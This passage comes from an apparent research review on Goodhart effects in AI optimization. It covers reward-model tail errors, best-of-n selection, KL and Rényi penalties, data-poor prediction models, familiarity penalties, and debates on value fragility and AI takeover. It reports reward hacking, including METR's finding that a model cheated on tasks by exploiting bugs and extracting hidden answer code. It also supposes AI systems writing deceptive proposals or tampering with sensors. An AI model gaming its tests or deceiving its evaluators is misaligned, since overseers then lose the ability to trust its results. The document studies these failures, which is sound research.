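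El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for power-law errors when the true value has an upper limit. If the overall correlation between the measurement and the true value is 0.9, a chooser should take at least the top 49%. Taking only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the true values a power-law tail too, though a thinner one than the error's, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million.

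### What ordinary data reveal about the tail

To model the tail correctly, a chooser has to know how often very large errors occur. Suppose the errors are normal except that one option in 100,000 gets an enormous positive error. Someone who checks the true values of 1,000 random options has a 1% chance of finding such an error. But among a million options, about ten will have one, and one of those ten will have the highest score.

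Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two proxies differ only in the top fraction *δ* of their scores, the average results of best-of-n differ by at most *n* × *δ* times the range of true values. A developer who has tested a proxy with 1,000 draws therefore can't rule out a failure at 100,000. The bound also means that a bad tail does little harm until selection is strong enough to reach it. In their simulations, the average true value started to fall by 512 draws whenever the errors had a t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, the tail is still technically heavy, but the average did not fall within that many draws.

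Tails are easy to misjudge, even with a large sample. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tried to compare the tails of toxicity scores for different language models. The usual measure is the tail index, which is zero for tails that decay exponentially, positive for power laws and negative for distributions with a hard upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. By Zhou's calculation, detecting a true difference of 0.1 takes at least 31,000 prompts, because the estimate uses only the top 5% of scores.

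Zhou also found that the choice of scale can create a heavy tail. The toxicity scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, and on that scale the estimated index was 0.9 to 1.2. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, the estimates were close to zero or slightly negative, and the standard tail model fitted properly. Toxicity scores are not reward model errors, but anyone estimating the tail of those errors would face the same problems and would also have to find the true value of each answer.

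### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers use a KL penalty partly because they expect reward errors to be small near the original model. But Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a heavy tail under that model, then for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, however small, some new model meets both.

Suppose the original model's rewards have the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. A new model is the same, except that one answer in 100 has a reward above 1,000. Those rewards average about 1,500, so the overall average rises by about 15. The KL divergence between the two models is only 0.15 nats. If instead one answer in 100,000 has a reward above a million, the gain is the same but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. With normally distributed rewards of the same variance, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of at least 37.5 nats.

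A model this close to the original can't have gained much true reward if the true reward has a light tail, so nearly all of the increase must be error. But if true reward and error are independent and both have light tails, then in theory the average true reward grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty, provided true reward itself has no upper limit.

The theorem shows that such bad models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that training will more often increase both the reward and the divergence. To show that the failure is possible, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters on a reward to which they had added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target. The reward eventually passed a billion, and the model's answers consisted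 largely of the word "the". Capping the reward would have prevented this, but a cap can do harm when extreme outcomes are real. If a program that trades shares has a capped reward, for example, losses beyond the cap don't reduce the reward any further.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which counts large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily. For order 2, it is

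log(average of new probability / old probability)

where the average is over the new model's answers. In the example with rewards above 1,000, this comes to 11.4 nats instead of 0.15, and in the example with rewards above a million it rises to 18.3. In their experiments, they gave the reward a heavy tail by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With a Rényi penalty, it generally rose and levelled off. Their theorem limits how much the proxy reward can grow, but does not guarantee that the true reward grows with it.

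### Measurements of reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked at the tails of the score distributions of two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's scores on 16,000 answers from a chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

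Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with the chat model's average of 0.33. But the chat model was so unlikely to produce it that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from that model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They conclude that the rewards are consistent with a light tail, which suggests that the errors have one too. Zhou points out that they did not fit the standard statistical model of a tail or check whether their estimates stayed stable when they changed the tail's cut-off.

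Later measurements mostly agree with theirs. In *BEACON* (2025), scores from another reward model were roughly normal, apart from outliers on an occasional prompt. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports nine more distributions, from mathematics problems. These were lopsided or had several peaks, but the top 20% of each closely fitted a normal curve. Aouad and colleagues plotted their gold model's scores for 8,192 answers to each of four prompts, and all four distributions were skewed toward low values.

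These distributions are all of scores, not errors, and they come from models that nobody had trained to exploit the reward model. Zhang and colleagues did train a model to do this, letting it search for token sequences that another reward model scored highly, whether or not they made sense. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal curve's, and the score from a separate reward model eventually fell. So a tail that is light when measured before training may not stay light during it.

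Gui and colleagues tested the outcome more directly, on tasks where a program could check the answers. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. Failures in the upper tail were rare, and all occurred in code generation. This is encouraging for moderate selection, but it leaves open what happens with thousands of answers per prompt.

### When errors depend on the option

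The weakest point of the theorems about selection is their assumption that the error is independent of the true value. Since the reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, Kwa and colleagues think dependent errors are the most likely explanation for the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores.

A light tail guarantees much less when the errors depend on the true values. Suppose true values have a standard normal distribution, and the proxy measures every option perfectly except those worth between −1 and 1, whose scores have normal errors with variance 4. If all the options had such errors, harder selection would raise the average true value without limit. Measuring the best options perfectly makes the result of hard selection much worse, because the highest scores then nearly all belong to mediocre options with lucky errors, and the average can't rise above 1. (The paper gives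 the limit as 0, but it is 1, because high scores favour the better options even among the mediocre ones.)

Gui and colleagues prove that, with normal errors and a limited range of true values, extreme selection picks whichever true value has the most variable errors. If the worst options have the most variable errors, the chooser ends up with one of them. A proxy can fail this way even if it is good at comparing ordinary options. In one simulation where selection eventually did harm, the proxy still ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time.

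Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the harm begins if right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

*n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, this is about 3,000 draws. If the standard deviations instead differ by 0.5, it is about seven draws.

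El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a still worse case, in which true values have no lower limit and the error has a heavier tail for worse options. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, so the usual checks would not reveal a problem. Yet as selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit.

In all these cases the error is still random once the true value is known. Suppose instead that an AI system writes research proposals and a person scores them. A proposal that misleads the person gets a high score because of what it says, and will probably mislead the next reader too. A system that searches harder for high scores will find more persuasive deceptions, even if the person's errors on ordinary proposals are small and light-tailed. To correct for this, a Bayesian would need to know which proposals are likely to be deceptive,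 and the distribution of past errors may contain no information about that.

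## Prediction models that are wrong where data are scarce

A model that predicts the results of decisions may be wrong in the same direction every time about options that people have rarely tried. If it overestimates them, an optimizer looking for high predictions will tend to choose them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that a model like this can pass all the usual checks and still predict a large benefit that doesn't exist.

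Researchers commonly fit a model to past data, use it to find better decisions, and then use a model to estimate the improvement. One team, worried about this practice, searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that reported improvements from optimized decisions. Of these, 53 relied on a model for the estimate, and 35 used the same model that had produced the decisions.

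### A town with few records

In one of their examples, with dollar amounts added, an agency places refugees in one of two towns, A and B. Each refugee has a work experience score, *x*, and the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In both towns, a refugee's weekly earnings differ from the average by $100 × *x*, plus some noise, so the choice of town doesn't affect anyone's expected earnings. The agency doesn't know this. In the past it placed refugees at random, but 999 out of every 1,000 went to B.

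The agency fits a model in which experience may matter more in one town than in the other:

predicted earnings in A = *p* × *x*

predicted earnings in B = (*p* + *q*) × *x*

The records from B show that *p* + *q* is about 100, but only the few records from A could show how to divide that total between *p* and *q*. To keep its estimates stable, the agency uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. For the true values, *p* = 100 and *q* = 0, this sum is 10,000. For *p* = 50 and *q* = 50, which fit the records from B equally well, it is only 5,000. If the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the records from A, the ridge estimates will be close to 50 and 50.

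The predictions are then right for B and wrong for A. For a refugee with *x* = −1, the model predicts earnings $100 below average in B and $50 below average in A. The agency therefore sends everyone with below-average experience to A. It expects this to raise weekly earnings by about $20 per refugee, averaged over all refugees, but the real gain is zero.

### Checks that the model passes

The model is very accurate on past data. Its typical (root-mean-square) error is $50 for refugees in A but only $1.58 over all refugees, because so few are in A. The predicted gain is more than twelve times this overall error.

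The model is also stable, because if the agency retrained it on new records of the same kind, the penalty would divide the 100 in the same way and the model would predict the same gain. It is well calibrated too, because nearly everyone in the past data went to B, where the predictions are right.

Valuing the winner with fresh data gave the firm choosing among projects an unbiased forecast, but that remedy fails here. The agency can train a second model on separate records and use it to evaluate the placements, but the second model will also overestimate the earnings of inexperienced refugees in A. In general, the predicted benefit of a set of decisions exceeds the true benefit by

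the average error of the evaluating model over the chosen options

Splitting the data makes this zero on average only if the evaluating model has no systematic error on those options.

Here the agency could remove the error by collecting enough records from A, because the true values of *p* and *q* are among those the model can learn. Bastani and colleagues give another example in which more data would not help. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the dose increases to 99% of the maximum, then falls to 0 at the maximum. A straight line through zero, fitted to unlimited data on random doses, has a typical error of only 0.06. But the line is highest at the maximum dose, where it predicts a benefit of 0.995 and the real benefit is zero. They concede that such a sudden drop may be unlikely in practice, but argue that realistic problems, with many characteristics and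 many possible decisions, contain far more places where a model can be wrong without much effect on its average error.

### The refugee simulation

To test whether this could matter in practice, Bastani and colleagues simulated a real proposal to place refugees by algorithm. Published studies of such algorithms had estimated that they would raise employment by 22 to 75%. The simulation had 43 locations and used the published distributions of refugees' characteristics, but no placement could do better than chance, because each refugee's probability of finding work was the average of a personal part and a location part. Suppose two refugees have personal parts of 0.6 and 0.2, and two towns have location parts of 0.5 and 0.1. Both ways of placing one refugee in each town give 0.7 expected jobs in total.

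Bastani and colleagues trained a model on 33,000 refugees and used it to place 250 new groups of 1,000. With gradient-boosted trees, the method used in one of the published studies, the model predicted that its placements would raise employment by around 60%. This gain was false, as were the smaller gains that two other kinds of model predicted. Bastani and colleagues warn that the ranking of the models changed when they varied the simulation.

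The 60% combines two kinds of error. The same model chose the placements and evaluated them, so part of the false gain is the ordinary optimizer's curse. When Bastani and colleagues evaluated the placements with models trained on resampled versions of the data, the false gain from boosted trees shrank but remained large. The false gain from penalized regression, a much more stable method, did not shrink, which suggests a systematic error. But resampled data overlap with the original data, so the argument that evaluating with fully separate data would not be enough rests mainly on the theoretical examples.

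A researcher can estimate how well the algorithm's recommendations would work without relying on a model. The estimate uses only the refugees whom chance had already sent to the location the algorithm recommends, and gives more weight to those who were less likely to be sent there. It is unbiased if the original placements were random, but it leaves out most of the data. With 43 equally large locations, it would use only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees.

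Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), several of whom had helped propose the algorithm, applied this method to the real records in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. In the original data, 33.7% of refugees found work, and the model had predicted that the algorithm would raise this by 13.2 percentage points. The model-free estimate was 14.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to 28.8), and an estimate that used the model but corrected it with real outcomes was 9.6 points (−4.5 to 23.6). Both intervals include zero, but the intervals in most of their other analyses did not. The algorithm therefore probably helps, but the intervals are too wide to show whether the model had overstated the gain by, say, a third.

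Bansak and colleagues point out that penalties like the one in ridge regression can also make a model underestimate a gain. If different towns suit different refugees, a penalty may shrink the differences the model predicts. In the example with two towns, the penalty instead made the model predict a difference that did not exist. A developer who knows only that a model is biased where data are scarce therefore doesn't know in which direction to correct it.

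### Why shrinkage misses the error

Suppose the agency applies the shrinkage formula, using the model's typical error on past data. The predictions have a standard deviation of about $100 and the errors one of $1.58, so the agency keeps

100² / (100² + 1.58²) = 99.975%

of each prediction. This lowers the predicted gain of $20 by half a cent. The formula treats the error as equally likely to be large for every refugee, but nearly all of it is in A. Even if the agency halved every prediction, it would expect a gain of $10 and send the same people to A.

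Ridge regression is a kind of shrinkage. Its coefficients are posterior means under a prior in which *p* and *q* each follow the same bell curve around zero. Averaged over all the worlds this prior allows, the predictions for A are neither too high nor too low. But under this prior, a large difference between the towns is as plausible as a large effect of experience. If the agency has good reason to think that towns rarely differ much, it can penalize *q* a hundred times as heavily as *p*. The fitted value of *q* is then about 1, and the predicted gain falls to about 40 cents.

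So a Bayesian correction exists, but the agency can't calculate it from the average error. It has to know which options are unlike those in the data, and how wrong the model may be about them. Knowing which options are unfamiliar isn't enough, because a model based on a well-understood mechanism may be right about an option that nobody has tried.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar options

When the agency doesn't know what the error is, it may still know how large it could be. In reinforcement learning, pessimism means subtracting an allowance for possible error from each prediction and choosing the option with the highest result. Suppose the agency allows for an error of $50 per unit of experience in A and none in B. For the refugee with *x* = −1, the prediction for A falls from −$50 to −$100, the same as for B, and the false advantage disappears. With an allowance of $25 per unit, the agency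 would still send this refugee to A.

Pessimism also rejects unfamiliar options that are good. Suppose experience really mattered only half as much in A, so the original predictions were right. Moving the less experienced refugees there would then raise earnings by $20 on average, but the pessimistic agency would see no reason to do it. The agency could hardly tell from past records whether the gain was real. To find out, it would have to place more people in A at random, which a rule that avoids A won't do. If the allowance is generous, pessimistic scores are also too low on average, so they help with choosing but are not good forecasts.

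Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much a developer who uses best-of-n sampling, or a similar method, can lose through a reward model's errors on rare answers. They compare the result with a target, which is some better way of answering. The coverage coefficient *C* measures how unusual the target is:

*C* = average of (probability under the target / probability under the original model)

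where the average is over the target's answers. If the target picks evenly from the best 1% of the original model's answers, *C* is 100.

Suppose the reward model's typical error over ordinary answers is 0.02. If all of the error is in that best 1%, the mean squared error there is 100 times as large, so the typical error there is 0.2. In general, the average error over the target's answers can be as large as √*C* times the typical error over ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues prove that every method of choosing answers has cases where it falls short of the target by at least a quarter of that amount, or 0.05 here. If the original model would never give some of the target's answers, *C* is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee.

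Best-of-*n* can make a rare answer up to *n* times as likely, so its potential loss from reward errors grows roughly in proportion to √*n*. Even with the best choice of *n*, dividing the typical error by eight may only divide the loss by four, whereas an ideal method would divide it by eight. Best-of-*n* comes close to the ideal only if the ratio of the target's probability to the original model's is small for every answer, which is a much stricter condition than a small average ratio. For example, if the target behaves like the original model, except that one time in 1,000 it gives an answer that the original gives one time in a million, the average ratio is about 2 but the largest is about 1,000.

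Huang and colleagues propose a pessimistic alternative. It discards answers that score below a cut-off and picks one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. One setting limits how much more likely any answer can become, however many answers the developer draws. In tests on school mathematics problems, best-of-*n* eventually became less accurate as *n* grew, but the pessimistic method did not. The ideal setting is the model's typical error divided by √*C*, where *C* measures how unfamiliar the good options are. The developer may know neither the typical error nor *C*.

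### Measuring familiarity

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this method is too conservative, because it restrains all departures from ordinary answers equally, regardless of how likely the reward model is to be wrong about them. Their method, called caution, gives each answer its own penalty.

To score an answer, a reward model first computes a long list of numbers, called features. Yu and colleagues train a second, smaller network to predict these features, using only ordinary answers from the language model. The smaller network should predict them well for answers like those it was trained on and badly for others, so its squared error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The developer subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward and keeps the answer with the highest result.

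They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter language model, drawing up to 512 answers per question. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder ones, and BigBench-Hard has difficult problems of other kinds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of draws, then at 512 draws.

| Task | Reward only | Reward and penalty | Penalty only |
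|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar answer, so the penalty worked better as a replacement for a bad score than as a correction to it.

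The penalty may also have worked partly by favouring answers in the usual format. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The answer did not follow the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another example, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first.

A familiarity penalty fails when the measure doesn't register the error. Yu and colleagues found an example with larger predictors, which had about half the prediction error of the small ones in training but led to slightly worse final accuracy (78.4 to 80.2% on GSM8K, compared with 81.3 to 82.2%). They think the larger predictors had become too good at predicting the features of unfamiliar answers as well, so those answers no longer stood out.

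It is also possible to measure the wrong thing. If the agency measured only how unusual each refugee was, it would find nothing odd about the people it sent to A, because they are like thousands of others in its records and only the combination of person and town is rare. A reward model may also be wrong about familiar answers. A misleading research proposal, for example, may look like any other, and so get a high score and no penalty. The proof that caution improves on best-of-n rules this out by assuming that the reward model is exactly right about the familiar features of an answer. It also assumes that nothing else affects an answer's true value, so an answer can't be good for an unfamiliar reason.

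### A score that changes meaning

Sometimes the difficulty is what the score measures, rather than how large the error is. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this horizon is the time a person would need for tasks that the system succeeds at 50% of the time, not how long the system can run.

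The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard practice is to count such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

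Given a prior for the time horizons of similar models, shrinkage could make each figure less sensitive to chance. But it can't settle which figure is right, because the two measure different things. The 11.3-hour figure counts only tasks that the model completed within the rules, while the 270-hour figure counts all passing results, including those obtained by cheating. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated would show what it can do without cheating only if it cheated equally often on tasks it could have solved within the rules and tasks it couldn't. To choose between the figures, METR would have to decide which ability to measure, and then find out what the model would have done on those tasks if it had not cheated.

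## Optimizing a goal that leaves something out

A score can be free of measurement error and still omit something people care about. Yudkowsky (2009) argued in *Value is Fragile* that such an omission could be ruinous in a powerful AI system. He wrote that unless the system's goals reliably inherit the details of human morality, the future "will contain almost nothing of worth."

Each of Yudkowsky's examples leaves out one part of human values. An AI with every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. An AI that valued the feelings people enjoy, but not what those feelings are about, would create the feeling of having helped a friend without helping anyone. An AI that valued everything except subjective experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he was unsure whether this was possible. He thought that more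 than one kind of omission would be fatal by itself, but not every kind. The essay mostly states this conclusion and leaves the argument to his earlier posts.

*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) uses "value fragility" for the claim that goals that differ only slightly lead to very different futures when someone optimizes them extremely hard. This could be a claim about goals, namely that most small changes to the right goal would be ruinous. Yudkowsky seems to suggest this in a passage that Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism*. Yudkowsky says that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value an AI created from it would fall off rapidly.

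The claim could also be about states. A goal may agree with true value in every familiar state and still rank a terrible state highest. Only this version of the claim describes extremal Goodhart. Changing "more" to "less" in a goal is a small change to the text with ruinous results, but it does harm in ordinary states too, so anyone who tested the goal would notice.

Carlsmith calls extremal Goodhart the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for value fragility. If the correlation between two goals breaks down in the much larger space that a powerful optimizer searches, the state that scores highest on one goal is, on average, no better than a random state by the other. Selecting on a score with heavy-tailed errors can have the same result. A firm might tolerate a random choice among ordinary projects, but a random arrangement of matter would contain no one. Carlsmith adds that the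 argument is incomplete until someone explains when and why the correlation breaks down.

### Food without water

A simple case shows how it can. An island settlement has ten workers, each of whom can supply either food or drinking water for 100 people. Let *a* be the number of people, in hundreds, that the food supply can support, and *b* the number that the water supply can support. Everyone needs both, so

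true value = min(*a*, *b*)

The settlement grew by adding workers in pairs, one for food and one for water, so *a* and *b* rose together until both reached 5. With all ten at work, *a* + *b* = 10, so more food means less water. The settlement then hands its planning to an optimizer scored only on food. The optimizer assigns all ten workers to food, which raises the score from 5 to 10 but lowers the true value from 5, the highest attainable, to 0.

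In the settlement's records, food supply matches true value almost perfectly. Suppose past true values were spread evenly between 0 and 5, and the food figures had a measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Shrinkage then keeps 99.5% of each figure's distance from the average of 2.5, so the forecast for *a* = 10 is

2.5 + 0.995 × (10 − 2.5) = 9.96

More records of the same kind make the settlement more confident in this forecast. If it fits a straight line to 100 records, the standard error of the line's prediction at *a* = 10 is about 0.05. With 10,000 records, the standard error is about 0.005, but the prediction is still wrong by about 10.

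The correction therefore doesn't make the forecast right. It leaves all the food figures in the same order, so it doesn't change the choice or recover any of the 5 units of value that perfect information would have secured.

Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a change of regime. True value equals *a* when *a* is at most 5 and 10 − *a* when it is higher, and all the records come from the lower range. In those records, *a*, *b*, their average and the smaller of the two fit equally well. An accurate record with *a* = 6 and *b* = 4, where the true value is 4, would have ruled out *a* and the average. One with *a* = 4 and *b* = 6 would have ruled out *b*. Without such records, only a prior that gave substantial weight to the other goals could have lowered the forecast.

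The harm also depends on people needing both things. If *a* and *b* were two equally good crops, true value would be *a* + *b*. A settlement that grew only the first crop would still get the maximum of 10, so omitting the second crop from the score would do no harm.

### When the harm has no limit

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out general conditions under which leaving something out of a goal does harm. In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, and more of each is always better. But resources are limited, so beyond some point an optimizer can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. A person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

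If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The final state is not necessarily bad, because these minimums may be tolerable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which the outcome must be bad. For every level of true value, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a bounded set. They loosely explain this as meaning that a world changed too much in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy and any level of true value, however low, a low enough floor on one missing attribute guarantees that true value ends up at or below that level, no matter how the robot optimizes. If the condition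 fails, a robot can fully optimize at least one incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss.

The settlement satisfies the condition because every state worth at least 4 has *a* and *b* both between 4 and 6. If the two crops were interchangeable and had no floors, the states worth at least 4 would include extremes such as *a* = 1,000 and *b* = −995, so the set would be unbounded and the condition would fail.

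Neither the crop nor the water supply can fall below zero, so the harm to the settlement stops there. Other attributes can fall much further. Suppose *a* is what a household spends, *b* is its savings, and the same formulas apply. If lenders allow a debt of 90, an optimizer scored on spending will raise *a* to 100 and lower the true value to −90. The theorem therefore gives unlimited harm only if the floors can be arbitrarily low, and the harm may be modest with any given floor.

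Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra true value it brings per unit of resources. Given some technical assumptions, it is enough that this sensitivity falls toward zero for each attribute as the attribute increases. This is common, since people usually benefit less from an additional amount of something when they already have more of it.

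Their own example is a service that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the others at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the optimizer raises revenue and engagement equally and lowers the other two equally, true value rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are both 7.07 and the other two are zero.

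They write that this example meets the conditions of their theorem, but strictly it does not. The limit applies to squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources rather than free them, and the optimizer gains nothing by doing it. The harm is therefore limited, and the starting point determines whether there is any. A service that started at 2 on every attribute, for a total of 8, would improve to 14.1.

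### Holding things constant and changing the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a remedy in which the robot is kept from affecting the missing attributes at all. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy correctly values the attributes it includes. They concede that this is hard to do, because there are presumably many missing attributes and nobody has a list of them.

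Another remedy is to let a person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot may be wasteful, because the robot could destroy a great deal of an attribute the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in the proxy. In that case, the safest course is to switch the robot off immediately. But if the robot never wastes resources, the person can give it a proxy made up of the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small enough increases in this proxy also increase true value.

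In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are a good proxy at first, because a unit of resources spent on revenue initially brings seven times as much value as one spent on diversity. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and optimizing the proxy further reduces value. A designer who stops there gets 20, the highest possible value, even though the proxy is incomplete. Continuing to optimize it would lower the value to 14.1.

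Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. At each step, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest constant. If each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit and takes more resources than the last, this process leads to the best possible state.

These remedies require the robot to move slowly enough for people to respond, and not to interfere with changes to its goal. They also require the designer to know how much of every attribute there is and how much it matters. This is demanding, since designers often omit an attribute because they can't measure it. In the recommendation example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call community well-being extremely challenging to measure.

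### Missing parts and small errors

The most developed objection to value fragility comes from Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She argues that Yudkowsky's examples show that value is lost when a whole component is set to zero, which is an odd meaning of "fragile" and implies little about smaller errors. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. But programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. Grace suspects that the worry dates from a time when people expected to write an AI's goals by hand. She says she does not know how to describe a goal that is close enough to a human's for an AI to have learned it through extensive training, yet still disastrous.

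If a proxy is close to the true value in every state, the loss from optimizing it is limited. When the two differ by at most *ε* everywhere, the state with the highest proxy value is worth at most 2*ε* less than the best state, because the proxy can overstate the value of the chosen state by at most *ε* and understate the value of the best one by at most *ε*.

The settlement shows what happens when closeness holds only in ordinary states. Suppose its score includes water but gives it slightly too little weight:

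score = *a* + 0.9*b*

Five workers on each task score 9.5 and ten workers on food score 10, so the optimizer again leaves everyone without water. Nothing is missing from this score, and in all the past records it is exactly proportional to true value. Now suppose the score has the right form but overstates the water supply by a tenth:

score = min(*a*, 1.1*b*)

The optimizer then divides the work so that *a* = 5.24 and *b* = 4.76, and the settlement supports 476 people instead of 500. Both scores contain an error of about a tenth, but only optimizing the first is disastrous, because it treats food as a substitute for water. So Grace is right that small errors need not be ruinous, but a goal that leaves nothing out can still lead to disaster.

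The comparison with faces also leaves out the effect of optimization. A face generator is built to produce typical faces, whereas an optimizer searches for the state with the highest score. An image optimized to score as high as possible on a face detector may look nothing like a face. An AI trained on human approval could similarly learn a goal that is accurate in familiar situations but gives a high score to tampering with the sensors people rely on to make everything appear to be going well. The error in that state could be enormous even if the average error in training was tiny.

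How likely such errors are depends on what the training data cover. People can judge states that nobody has visited. For example, anyone could tell the settlement that food without water is worthless. A system that learns from human writing has far more information about extremes than the settlement's records contain. This supports Grace's optimism about omissions that people would recognize in a description, but it gives less reason for optimism about states that people would misjudge, such as those in which someone has tampered with the sensors.

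### Other people's goals

Grace also points out that human values span a range. People would probably disagree somewhat even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within this range, a future shaped by them would be no worse, in expectation, than one shaped by some other person. Showing that alignment will be imperfect therefore doesn't settle whether it will be close enough.

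Carlsmith takes up the same comparison but finds it less reassuring. He says the argument from extremal Goodhart applies to any difference in values, so it counts against other people's goals as well. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with life in an experience machine, which Yudkowsky regards as worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree on a great deal with negative utilitarians, who want only to prevent suffering, but at the extreme the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would prefer it empty. Even reading a book might slightly change a person's values, which by this argument would make their future self a threat.

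This could mean that the argument proves too much, or that people would ruin the future for one another if they had enough power. Carlsmith thinks that many people would do far better than a machine that maximizes only paperclips, which suggests that not every difference in values would ruin the future. But history can't show which reading is right, because nobody has ever had the power to rearrange the whole universe. People with different values live together partly because checks and balances keep any one of them from optimizing too hard.

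The outcome also depends on how the AI's goal differs from the human one. *On the fragility of values* considers an AI that has the complete human goal plus an extra one. If the extra goal is worth little compared with the whole, maximizing the sum still produces a good world. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once fully specified, and that the fragile step is defining them. A reader replied that even a value missing from the goal may survive as a by-product, just as people today produce a lot of carbon dioxide without trying to. In the settlement, if the workers needed water to grow food, an optimizer whose only goal was food would still supply some water.

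### Stopping before the extreme

An optimizer does this kind of harm only if it can reach the extreme states and has a reason to reach them. Grace notes that exact maximization is computationally intractable, so no real system achieves it. She also argues that if hard optimization usually has bad side effects, customers will prefer systems that do useful work in predictable ways. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, argues similarly that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. He concedes that even minor flaws in a system's long-term goals could be a serious problem if it pursued those goals extremely hard, but denies that developers need to build such systems.

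A good outcome can also be rare among the possibilities without being hard to reach. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that the future could fall far short of its potential even if there were no obvious catastrophe and people got most of what they wanted for themselves. The follow-up, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), warns against concluding that a very good future is therefore unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because designers aimed for flight.

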